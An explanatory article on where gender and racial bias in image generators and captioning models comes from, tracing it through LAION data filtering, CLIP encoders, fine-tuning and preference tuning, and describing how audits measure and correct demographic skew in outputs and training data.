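# How bias in image generators and captioning models is traced to training data and changed by fine-tuning

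## How these models are built and where bias can enter

A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces a picture from a written request called a prompt. A captioning model produces a sentence describing a picture. Developers train both on very large collections of images with accompanying text, mostly from the web, and both kinds of model often show women, men and racial groups in stereotyped roles. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) reports tests of ChatGPT's new image generator on prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". In these tests, 79% of the people pictured alone were male and 67% were white. For DALL·E 3, the company's previous generator, the figures were 86% and 90%.

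Requests like these, which name a role or activity but no gender, race or age, are called neutral prompts. The percentages describe perceived gender and race, which people or classifiers label from appearance. Such a label can be wrong for a real person, but the people in generated pictures do not exist, so only their appearance can be labeled.

Skew is the distance between a group's share and a stated baseline, which can be equal shares, the training data or real-world statistics. Choosing a baseline requires some knowledge of the training data and of what developers do to a model afterwards. Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, is the easiest generator to follow through this process because its developers used public data and listed their steps. It predates preference tuning, a stage that is now routine, so this section uses Qwen-Image, a generator from 2025, as the example for that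 stage.

### From web pages to training pairs

The raw material came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived public web pages since 2008. LAION, another non-profit, searched the archive for images with alt-text, the short description that a web page holds for screen readers and search engines. This produced about 50 billion image-text pairs, according to Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) in *LAION-5B*. The text in each pair is the image's caption, whether a person or software wrote it. Website owners choose whom to picture and which details to mention, and any imbalance in those choices carries over into the crawl. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, found that men made up 57–61% of the faces in the finished dataset by one classifier's count and over 70% by another's.

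Much alt-text is useless as a description, so LAION needed an automatic way to discard bad pairs. It used OpenAI's CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, in a shared space. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI trained them on about 400 million web pairs, collected with roughly 500,000 search queries. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The closeness of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which equals 1 when they point the same way. LAION dropped every English pair with a similarity below 0.28. Filtering removed around 90% of the data and left 5.85 billion pairs as a pretraining corpus, the very large dataset on which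 a model first trains.

A high CLIP score means that an image-text pair fits the associations, including social ones, that CLIP learned from its own training data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, another dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and sampled about 11,000 images with a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The male share rose from about 59% to about 62%, although the filter was not designed to select by gender.

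Safety filters can have the same side effect. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two copies of an earlier generator trained with identical settings, one on unfiltered data and one on data without violent and sexual images. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on unfiltered data produced mostly men, while the copy trained on filtered data produced almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers used for filtering might also be biased.

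Current pipelines use more of these steps. *Lens* (2026) describes nine, including filters for sexual content, aesthetic score, blur and brightness, which left about 800 million images. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages for a corpus of billions of pairs, of which about 13% are pictures of people. At one stage the team retrieved extra portraits, including images of celebrities, who are not representative of the general population. The team also used a captioning model to write new captions for part of the data, kept the original web text for another part, and merged the two for a third part. Any patterns in how the captioning model describes men and women therefore enter the generator's training data.

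### Pretraining and the text encoder

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. During training, the software compresses each image to an eighth of its height and width and mixes in random noise. A neural network receives the noisy version and the caption and predicts the noise. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise, repeating this perhaps 50 times with the prompt supplied at each step. A decoder then expands the result to full size. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so a neutral prompt can produce many different pictures, and researchers can measure what share of them show women.

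Qwen-Image uses a close relative of this method called flow matching. Let $x_0$ be the compressed image, $x_1$ the noise and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. The mixture is $x_t = t x_0 + (1-t) x_1$, and the direction from noise to image is $x_0 - x_1$. The network $v_\theta$ gets the mixture, the value of $t$ and a numerical encoding $h$ of the prompt, and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, h) - (x_0 - x_1) \rVert^2.$$

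The formula has no term for gender or race. It rewards a close match to the corpus, so a network that fitted perfectly would, for any given caption, show women as often as the corpus does. Pretraining of this kind should therefore reproduce a skew at about its original size. But real networks fit imperfectly, and their errors could increase the share of whichever group is more common.

The encoding $h$ comes from a separate model, the text encoder. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers took the encoder from CLIP and kept it fixed. The image-generating part of the system receives only the vectors that CLIP produces for "nurse", not the word itself. If those vectors lie close to the ones for "woman", that closeness can influence every picture of a nurse. Hong and colleagues review an earlier study which found that CLIP matched images of men to "executive"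 or "doctor" more often than it did images of women. A skew from this source may be absent from the generator's own training data, because OpenAI trained CLIP on other data, which it never released. Qwen-Image has a much larger encoder, a language model that also takes images as input and has its own training history.

### Fine-tuning, preference tuning and sampling

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or towards a chosen score. It can be extensive. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained for 431,000 steps on general and high-resolution images, then for 740,000 steps, nearly two thirds of the total, on images that an automatic aesthetic predictor had rated above about 5. Selecting images by aesthetic score also changes who appears in the training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found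 that the LAION predictor, at a stricter cut-off of 6.5, favoured images whose captions mention women and tended to exclude those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. The CLIP filter has the opposite gender bias, so the net effect of a pipeline is hard to predict from any one stage.

The Qwen Team relied on human annotators for its fine-tuning set and required images to be "clear, rich in detail, bright, and photorealistic". The brightness requirement might favour images of people with lighter skin. This is speculation, but an auditor could test it.

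Preference tuning comes next. It favours images that people preferred, or raises the score from a reward model, a model that rates images in place of a human judge. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes both routes. In the first, annotators look at several images generated from one prompt and pick the best and the worst, and training moves the generator towards the former and away from the latter. In the second, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and a reward model gives each a score $R_i$. Training then strengthens or weakens the tendency to make each image according to its advantage,

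$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

All the images in a group are generated from the same prompt. If the prompt is "a lawyer", the images still differ in who the lawyer is, and a small but consistent preference for one kind of face gives that kind a positive advantage on average in every round. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits the drift but doesn't remove the preference. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses this method. Researchers trained a reward model on human votes between two images, then had two recent generators make 24 images per prompt. *CRAFT* (2026) uses the scores earlier, to choose which of the model's own images go into its fine-tuning set.

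After training, a setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly sampling pushes a picture towards the prompt. The Stable Diffusion developers use 7.5 in their example code. A higher value can reduce variety, and may make less common faces appear even less often.

Newer systems add a language model. With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT wrote the generator's prompt. The generator that OpenAI tested in 2025 is part of the language model GPT-4o and is autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that reasons and searches the web before producing a picture. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reported that OpenAI declined to specify the architecture, so it is unknown whether the system still uses diffusion. In any of these systems, the language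 model can add "he" or "a young woman" to a user's neutral prompt before image generation starts.

### Captioning models

A captioning model typically joins an image encoder, which turns the picture into vectors, to a text generator, which produces the caption word by word. At each step, the generator assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the captions in the data. Those captions may come from paid annotators, as in MS-COCO, a standard dataset with five captions per image. They may also come from the web, as in the subset of LAION-5B used to train BLIP, a well-known captioning model.

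Annotators who cannot make out a face may guess the person's gender from the clothes or the setting, and the guess becomes training data. A captioning model can then enlarge the skew when it chooses words. If the training captions call 70% of indistinct snowboarders "a man", a model that always picks the most probable word will write "man" for all of them. The usual caption scores do little to prevent this because they measure overlap with reference captions, so a caption that repeats the annotators' guess scores well. Fine-tuning a model to raise such a score could reinforce the guess.

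### Three baselines, three answers

Tide wardens are an invented occupation in which 45% of workers are women. Women appear in 20% of the training images with "tide warden" in the caption, and in 30% of the pictures a generator draws of tide wardens.

| Question | Women's share in the baseline | Answer when the output has 30% women |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output unequal? | 50% (equal shares) | Yes, by 20 points |
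| Is it more unequal than the training data? | 20% | No, it is 10 points less unequal |
| Is it more unequal than the world? | 45% | Yes, by 15 points |

A critic could correctly say that the model under-represents women, and its developer could correctly reply that the model is less biased than its data. If women instead made up 10% of the profession, the third answer would change to "no" even though the model stayed the same.

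Only the second question concerns bias amplification, which occurs when the output is skewed in the same direction as the training data, but more strongly. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) calculate it as $|G - 50| - |T - 50|$, where $G$ and $T$ are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. For the tide warden this gives 20 − 30 = −10, which is negative because the model reduced the skew. They leave out occupations where the output and training data are skewed in opposite directions.

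*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of bias amplification before today's generators existed, for models that label what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training images but 16% in the model's predictions. The average amplification was 0.050, or five percentage points, across all activities and 0.036 across objects in MS-COCO. Activities with a stronger initial skew showed more amplification. When a labelling model calls a male cook a woman, the error can be checked against the photograph, but a generator given a neutral prompt has no photograph to check its output against.

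None of the baselines is correct by default. Seshadri and colleagues say that a model that only preserves the bias in its data may still be undesirable, and OpenAI does not claim that any single balance is "correct". Using a real-world baseline also requires choosing which part of the world to use. In 2023, researchers at Leipzig University and Hugging Face found that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion over-represented men relative to the US workforce, according to the news item *Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data*.

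### Why the cause matters

The remedy for an unequal output depends on its cause, which the output alone does not reveal. OpenAI had trained a model without its content filter for comparison, so it knew that the filter had made the "ceo" problem worse and could correct for it specifically. A small classifier estimated how likely each remaining image was to come from the unfiltered data rather than the filtered data, and training weighted the image by the ratio of the two probabilities. An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, for example, had a weight of four. This reduced the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" to about 1% each. The correction did not address the original imbalance in the web data, a harder problem that OpenAI said it was still studying.

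If sampling caused the bias, a developer could fix it by changing a setting, without retraining the model. A skewed reward model could introduce bias during fine-tuning even if the generator's pretraining data was perfectly balanced. Fixing that would require correcting the preference votes used to train the reward model or the scores it produces.

Developers can sometimes reduce bias at a different stage from the one where it entered. Zhao and colleagues constrained their model's predictions without changing the training data, which removed 40.5% of the bias amplification for activities and 47.5% for objects with almost no loss of accuracy. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples after pretraining. Such corrections can work even when the source of the bias isn't fully understood, but they may fail when a developer changes the reward model or the sampling settings.

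Tracing bias to its source requires access to the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes that data in one general paragraph and gives no figures on who appears in the pictures. Outsiders can count how often different groups appear in such a system's output and compare those shares with an equal split or a census, but they can't compare them with the training data. Much of the evidence on causes therefore comes from Stable Diffusion and other open models.

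## Measuring who appears in generated images

To measure the skew in a generator's output, researchers choose neutral prompts, generate many images for each, discard the images without a clear person, label the perceived gender and race of the people in the rest, and compute each group's share.

*Stable Bias* (2023), an early audit by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, covered about 150 occupations and found mostly men and mostly white people in the output of Stable Diffusion and other generators, according to the summary in Gupta and Brown's *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026). In another early audit, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), Naik and Nushi collected 50 pictures of a "person" from each of two generators. DALL·E 2 drew men in 70% of them, while Stable Diffusion drew women in 66%. They also compared the share of women in images of 43 occupations with US labour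 statistics. DALL·E 2 came within five points of the real share in eight occupations and Stable Diffusion in seven. With 50 images, even a generator that matched an evenly split occupation exactly would miss by more than five points about half the time, so chance explains some of the misses, but it can't explain 35 out of 43.

### Choosing the prompts

A good neutral prompt names a role without hinting at who fills it, and it reliably produces a person. Naik and Nushi tried several phrasings and kept "a portrait of" for DALL·E 2 and "a photo of" for Stable Diffusion because those produced the best faces. Since the prompts differed, a difference between the two models might come partly from the wording.

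Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change who appears in the images. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran four prompts 400 times each on two commercial models. GPT Image 1.5 produced women in 0.8% of the images for "a human being" and in 72.5% for "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women in at least 86% of the images for every prompt. Across both models and all prompts, 61.5% of the images showed women, which looks fairly balanced but doesn't reflect either model's output.

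Translating prompts can also distort these measurements. In *BAFIS* (2026), about 70% of the faces that the generator Playground v2.5 produced from plain English occupation prompts were male, compared with more than 80% for the German versions. Most German job titles are masculine in their basic form, so a German prompt that looks neutral may already suggest a man.

Auditors use several phrasings per role. Gupta and Brown used five for each of 20 occupations. The choice of occupation also determines the real-world baseline, and job titles don't always match a statistical category. A "cleaner" could be a janitor or a housekeeping cleaner, and in the US women make up about 29% of janitors and about 89% of housekeeping cleaners. Gupta and Brown took a weighted average of 46%, so the gap they report for cleaners depends on which job the pictures show.

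### How many images to generate

A share computed from a sample has a margin of error. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent images shows women, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If 30% of 100 generated images show women, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 100} \approx 0.09$, or 9 points. The true share, which an unlimited number of images would give, plausibly lies between 21% and 39%. With 500 images, the margin is 4 points. Comparing two models takes more images because both shares are uncertain. With 100 images from each model, the margin on the difference is about 13 points.

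Gupta and Brown generated 100 images per occupation with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, but only 20 per occupation with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. With so few images, GPT-image-1's result of 35% men among nurses is compatible with a true share anywhere from 14% to 56%. Gupta and Brown also report that newer versions of Stable Diffusion are more sensitive to how the prompt is phrased, because the standard deviation of the male share across five phrasings rose from 9.6 points in the oldest version to 13.3 in the newest. But each phrasing had only 20 images. At a true share of 80%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 9 points, so much of the apparent sensitivity may be noise.

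An auditor who only wants an average over thousands of prompts can generate fewer images for each. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated eight images per prompt and found that their overall scores hardly changed when they used only one. For any single prompt, an estimate from eight images would have a margin of error of up to 35 percentage points.

### Discarding unclear images

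Some prompts don't produce usable images of people. Naik and Nushi dropped "a garbage collector", which mostly gave pictures of containers, and "a tax collector", which gave caricatures. They also dropped prompts where equipment hid the face, such as photographers behind cameras. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, wanted to blend many faces into one portrait, so they filtered more strictly. Their software removed images with no detectable face and those with a turned or tilted head.

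Discarding images without a visible face can shift the result. If a generator tends to put male welders behind masks and leave female welders' faces visible, the remaining images will overstate the share of women. An audit should therefore report how many images were discarded for each prompt.

Keeping unclear images is worse than excluding them, because the labelling software then has to guess. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on over 800 pictures of faceless or obscured workers. When asked to describe the scene, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When the prompt required a one-word guess, all four labelled hairdressers male in 88–97% of the pictures, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. Auditors need to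 give the labelling software an "unclear" option and exclude the images that receive it.

Gupta and Brown ran their classifier, DeepFace, with a setting that returns "Man" or "Woman" even when the software finds no face. They report that all 8,100 images had detectable faces, but a run with that setting can't establish this.

### Correcting labelling errors

Naik and Nushi had three crowd workers label each image and took the majority answer. Labeling by hand is slow and costly, so larger audits mostly use software, whose errors distort the measured share of each group.

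Suppose that women make up 10% of the people in a set of images, and that a classifier mislabels 5% of the women as men and 5% of the men as women. It correctly labels 95% of the women, which contributes 9.5 points, and adds 5% of the men, which contributes another 4.5. The auditor reads 14%. In general, if $p$ is the true share of women, $a_w$ the fraction of women labelled correctly and $a_m$ the fraction of men labelled correctly, the observed share is

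$$q = p\,a_w + (1-p)(1-a_m).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q-(1-a_m)}{a_w+a_m-1} = \frac{0.14-0.05}{0.90} = 0.10.$$

The margin of error must also be divided by 0.90, which makes it slightly larger. When errors are equal in both directions, as here, they move every measured share towards 50% and make a generator look less skewed than it is.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) tested a correction of this kind on thousands of generated faces that people had labelled by hand. In one test, a classifier with about 97% accuracy gave a share off by 5% of its true value, and the correction cut the error to 0.6%. Some of the fairness improvements in earlier papers were smaller than the uncorrected error.

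The correction requires separate accuracy figures for women and men, on images like those in the audit. Accuracy varies a lot between classifiers. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares three on 40,000 generated images with a known intended gender: FairFace was right 99.2% of the time, DeepFace 81.3% and InsightFace 77.5%. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), DeepFace correctly labelled at least 98.5% of generated men, while the classifiers generally made more errors on women. InsightFace did worst on Black women, and correctly labelled only 1% of the "unhappy" Black women generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5. If a classifier is right about 99% of men and 70% of women, it will label 35.5% of the people in an evenly split set of images as women.

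Errors like these may explain why two studies disagree widely about the gender of generated nurses. Gupta and Brown, using DeepFace, found men in 40% of the nurse images from SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) labelled SDXL's nurses with the language model GPT-5-mini and found that 99% were women. Both studies used the prompt "a photo of a nurse", among others. Gupta and Brown checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48, but the sample covered all occupations and probably contained only a dozen or so women. Gupta and Brown also ran SDXL at half its intended width and height, which may have degraded the faces. Their most surprising result, that 57.6% of the images for traditionally female occupations show men, is doubtful until someone relabels the images.

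GPT-5-mini could err in the opposite direction, for example by labelling an ambiguous figure in scrubs as a woman. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that its biases about occupations may influence the labels. Their pipeline agreed with human annotators on about 83% of labels, but this figure covers clothing, objects and camera angle as well as gender. The risk of biased labels is greatest when the labeller and the generator share a bias, because the labeller then classifies unclear cases according to the stereotype being tested. Qwen2.5-VL, one of the models that labelled most hairdressers male, belongs to the same model family as the text encoder in Qwen-Image. These errors differ between occupations, so no single correction removes them, and an auditor would have to check a sample by hand for each occupation.

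### What the labels leave out

Nearly all of these studies sort people into men and women. They label an androgynous figure as a man, a woman or "unclear", so they can't measure how often non-binary people appear. Luo and colleagues used only two categories because they saw no reliable way to infer a non-binary identity from a picture.

Race labels are even harder to compare. Naik and Nushi used seven categories. Luo and colleagues used four, and left out Latino people because the term covers people of many appearances. Someone counted as Latino in the first study might therefore be counted as white in the second. Classifiers also make more errors on race than on gender. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), FairFace's classifier reached 94% accuracy for gender on a standard set of photographs but 72% for race.

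Instead of assigning race labels, software can measure skin tone from pixels. Balestri masked out eyes, lips and hair, corrected for the colour of the lighting, and matched the remaining skin to the ten steps of the Monk scale. DeepFace had labelled about 96% of the people from both commercial models as white, but the Gemini model's people had darker skin on average than the other model's, by more than 1.6 steps for the prompt "a person". Make-up may explain part of this gap, because the Gemini model's mostly female subjects often wore it. Skin tone also can't distinguish a South Asian person from a Latino person with the same complexion, so it complements race labels but doesn't replace them.

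### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Kolli and colleagues tested whether stereotypes weaken when the setting changes. They generated 66,240 images of 92 occupations with SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, using prompts that named the occupation with no setting, in a fitting setting or in an unrelated one. Women made up 99% of nurses in all four models, and the share varied by at most five points between settings. Carpenters were 97–100% male. Kolli and colleagues chose the published examples to illustrate persistent associations, so these examples don't represent the average occupation.

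In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a user can override a stereotype by asking for the opposite. They wrote each scene in three versions: one neutral, one naming the stereotypical attribute and one naming its opposite. Given the neutral version, Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%. The researchers had kept only the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705, in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so the 52% is not a general rate. When GPT-5.4 labelled the images instead of Qwen3-VL, the figure fell to 37%, mainly because GPT-5.4 more often answered that the image showed neither attribute.

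In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. It drew a man in every sampled image for "a woman mover helping with relocation". Commercial models have similar defaults. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is most stereotyped, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 on the neutral prompts, slightly above Qwen-Image's 3.39, even though the selection of scenes put Qwen-Image at a disadvantage. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 3.16 but returned no image for 21% of requests, many of them about race or religion, so its score covers an easier set.

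Formats other than photographs may also be worth testing. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, KAIST, 2026) used 140 English and Korean prompts that describe two people without saying which of them, for example, is incompetent. The researchers judged by hand whether each image gave that role to the stereotyped person, the other person or neither. Across four proprietary models, 25.9% of photos were biased. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for four-panel comics.

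The models also assigned the role more often in comics than in photos. Averaged over the models and languages, about 62% of photos and 18% of comics were neutral. Among the outputs that did assign the role, about 69% of photos and 54% of comics were biased. Comics therefore expose users to more stereotypes, but the models' preference for the stereotype looks weaker when they do assign a role. Two open models, SDXL and FLUX.1, had almost no biased outputs because they followed the prompts too poorly to show who did what, so their low scores aren't evidence of fairness.

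BiasIG is the broadest of these benchmarks, with 47,040 prompts on occupations, personal characteristics and social relationships. Luo and colleagues ran it on eight open models released between 2022 and 2024. Their main score compares demographic shares in the generated images with real-world shares. The models scored from 82 to 89 out of 100, but even a heavily biased model can score in this range. The score is $50(1+\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists of shares, so a generator that drew only men for an evenly split occupation would still get 85.

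The benchmark's more useful idea is to distinguish ignoring a group from discriminating against it. Luo and colleagues pair a favourable prompt with an unfavourable one, such as "rich" and "poor". They call it ignorance if a model over-represents white people for both prompts, and discrimination if it over-represents them among the rich and under-represents them among the poor. The factor starts at 0.5, falls towards 0 for ignorance and rises towards 1 for discrimination, with larger deviations counting for more. All eight models scored between 0.63 and 0.66, on the side of discrimination. But the method can miss discrimination. If white people are 30% of the baseline, 95% of the rich and 60% of the poor, the pair counts entirely as ignorance, despite the strong link between whiteness and wealth.

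### Why output tests do not show a cause

If a generator draws men in 90% of its pictures of CEOs, men may have made up 90% of the CEOs in its pretraining corpus, or they may have made up 75% and a high guidance scale raised the share. A reward model could also have scored images of male executives higher during fine-tuning, or a language model could have added "he" to the prompt without the user seeing it. The pictures might look the same in every case.

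Luo and colleagues attribute ignorance to a shortage of training images of some groups, and discrimination to stereotyped patterns in how often words appear alongside each group in the training captions. PixArt-Σ was trained on far less data than the other models but had a similar factor, which they take as a sign that the associations in the data matter more than its size. This explanation is plausible, but PixArt-Σ also has a different architecture and text encoder, and a biased text encoder could itself link wealth to whiteness.

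Finding the same bias in several models doesn't prove that it came from their training data. The four generators in ContextBias may all draw nurses as women because they learned from similar web pages, but three of them also use CLIP text encoders, which could contribute to the bias.

BiasIG's comparison of SDXL with three faster models that developers derived from it comes closest among these benchmarks to isolating a stage. SDXL scored 89.3, and the derived models scored between 85.8 and 87.8. All four share SDXL's pretraining, so the drop must have arisen later. But the faster models had further training and also sample in fewer steps, usually with less guidance, and either or both of these differences could explain the drop.

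## Counting who appears in the training data

If a generator draws nearly all carpenters as men, the simplest explanation is that it learned from pictures of male carpenters. To check this, an auditor finds the training images with "carpenter" in the caption and calculates what share show women. This measures co-occurrence, or how often a caption word appears with images of a given group. Web captions rarely state anyone's gender or race, so software has to judge both from millions of pictures.

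Most audits use two collections from LAION. LAION-400M, from 2021, has about 414 million English image-text pairs. LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, has about 2.3 billion. LAION distributes captions and links to images, so auditors have to download the images themselves, and many links no longer work.

### Early audits of captions

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M within weeks of its release. When they typed ordinary words such as "Latina" and "aunty" into LAION's search page, it returned images from pornographic websites. The search page used CLIP to match words with images, so the results could reflect CLIP's associations as well as the dataset's contents. To separate the two, they collected every caption with a given word and checked whether the caption or the web address also contained one of seven terms, including "porn", "hot"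 and "adult". This was true of 34.1% of the 34,516 captions with "Desi" (a word for South Asian people), 28.2% of those with "Latina" and 16.4% of those with "nun".

These percentages are less reliable than the search results. A plain string search for "hot" also matches "photo", and a search for "adult" matches an advertisement for an adult-size nun costume. There is also no figure for captions in general, so nobody can tell how far above normal 34% is. LAION's image filter had marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" pairs as unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as evidence that the filter was unreliable, but false matches in the string search would also produce a low count.

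Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, replaced the word list with a classifier that detects hate speech. They ran it on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. It flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344% from the larger one. The paper reports an increase of nearly 12%, a cautious figure that compares the top of the smaller dataset's margin of error with the bottom of the larger one's. The estimates themselves differ by 15%, or about one more flagged caption in every 2,000. LAION had loosened its CLIP filter by lowering the similarity threshold from 0.30 to 0.28, which may explain the increase. The classifier is also imprecise. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 out of 1 to a headline about Biden's spending going to "illegal immigrants", which is partisan but milder than most of what people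 call hate speech.

These audits could not establish who appears in the data, because a caption can be hateful whoever is in the picture. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the caption audit, also examined the data's effect on models. It reported that training on the larger dataset made CLIP models five times as likely to associate Black men's faces with the word "criminal". *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) described a fuller test with more mixed results. In it, 14 CLIP models matched photographs of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt, to one of eight labels, of which only "human being" was harmless. In the larger models, increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, the same increase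 lowered it by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men.

Only one large architecture was available in versions trained on both datasets, so the evidence for the increase comes from a single design. Still, the same change in data had opposite effects on different models, which an auditor could not have predicted from the captions alone.

### Labelling 200 million people

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined the dataset's images. They had downloaded 375.7 million of them, 90.7% of the original set, in September 2022.

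The object detector YOLO11 drew a box around each person it found, 276.8 million in all. The researchers accepted boxes with a confidence as low as 0.25, because they could discard a false box later but could not recover a missed person. A human annotator checked 200 images and judged 82.5% correct. In another 10%, the detector had drawn a box around something other than a person, and in 7.5% it had missed somebody. The team also tested the detector on two datasets labeled with gender and either ethnicity or skin tone, because missing more women than men would distort every later count. The differences were small and ran in opposite directions in the two datasets.

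Many boxes were too small to judge. The team gradually shrank 1,286 labelled pictures and found that software needed at least 30 pixels on the shorter side to match human gender labels 90% of the time. After the team dropped smaller boxes, 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images remained.

For gender, three vision-language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. All three agreed on about 73% of them. The researchers drew 25,000 boxes per label from these, but "mixed" was so rare that for that label they also included some boxes on which only two models agreed. They then trained a smaller classifier on this set and used it to label the whole corpus.

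The classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. But those boxes also came from the agreed cases, which are easier than average, and the corpus contains many boxes like the 27% without agreement. On two outside datasets with human labels, accuracy was 95% and 90%, though the team believes errors in the human labels explain much of the lower figure.

Race was harder to label. The researchers searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, and took a million boxes for each of seven groups. They kept a box only if all three models agreed on the group and it matched the one suggested by the caption. This left 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The remaining Latino examples are probably people who fit a narrow idea of how Latinos look, so the classifier may label many other Latinos as white or unclear. The classifier reached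 87.4% accuracy, again on cases where the labels agreed.

Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 70% of images and would agree on 15% by chance, kappa is 0.65. For race, Girrbach and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.638 between the classifier and the humans, and 0.654 between the two humans. The software therefore does about as well as another annotator would. This isn't the same as being right, since the two people often disagreed about who looked white, Latino or Middle Eastern.

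The classifier never labeled someone male whom the annotators had labeled female, or the reverse. But when a person was mostly hidden and the annotators had chosen "unclear", it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing, which could inflate the count of male builders, for example.

### Who appears, and with which words

Men account for about 42% of the boxes and women for 35%, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Among people with a clear gender, about 55% are men. White people make up about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race, so white people make up over 55% of the rest.

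Girrbach and colleagues say the surplus of men explains why CLIP models treat men as the default. The surplus may contribute, but an overall split of 55 to 45 cannot by itself explain why generators almost always draw carpenters as men. The link between gender and particular words matters more for that pattern. Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women, so most of their captions are paired with a single gender, and a model has many chances to learn such links.

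To study one set of links, the team took 63 crime-related words and measured who appears in images whose captions contain them. If a group's share is $s_0$ in the whole dataset and $s_1$ in the crime images, the relative change is

$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{s_0}.$$

In the crime images, the share of men was 57% higher than expected, the share of Black people 51% higher and the share of Middle Eastern people 206% higher, about three times its usual level. The shares of white and East Asian people were both 22% lower. White people are probably still the largest group in these images because they are so numerous in the dataset.

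"Expected" here means the share if crime words had nothing to do with gender or race, not a crime rate. A caption about an arrest may accompany a picture of a police officer, a judge or a victim, and some matches have nothing to do with crime. For example, "thug" would match the rapper Young Thug, and "battery" would match a phone accessory. The classifier may also have inflated the Middle Eastern figure. It learned that category partly from images with "Iraq" or "Syria" in the caption, and if many of those were war photographs, it may treat fatigues and a rifle as signs of being Middle Eastern. The association can still bias a model, because the model learns from the same imperfect pairs of images and captions.

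The tone of captions also differs by gender. Among captions that were not neutral, a standard sentiment score rated 33% as negative for images of men and 21% for images of women. For images of Middle Eastern people, the figure was 40%. Yet the hate-speech classifier from the 2023 audit gave higher scores to captions for images of women, many of them pornographic. An auditor using only the sentiment score would have concluded that the dataset treats women better than men.

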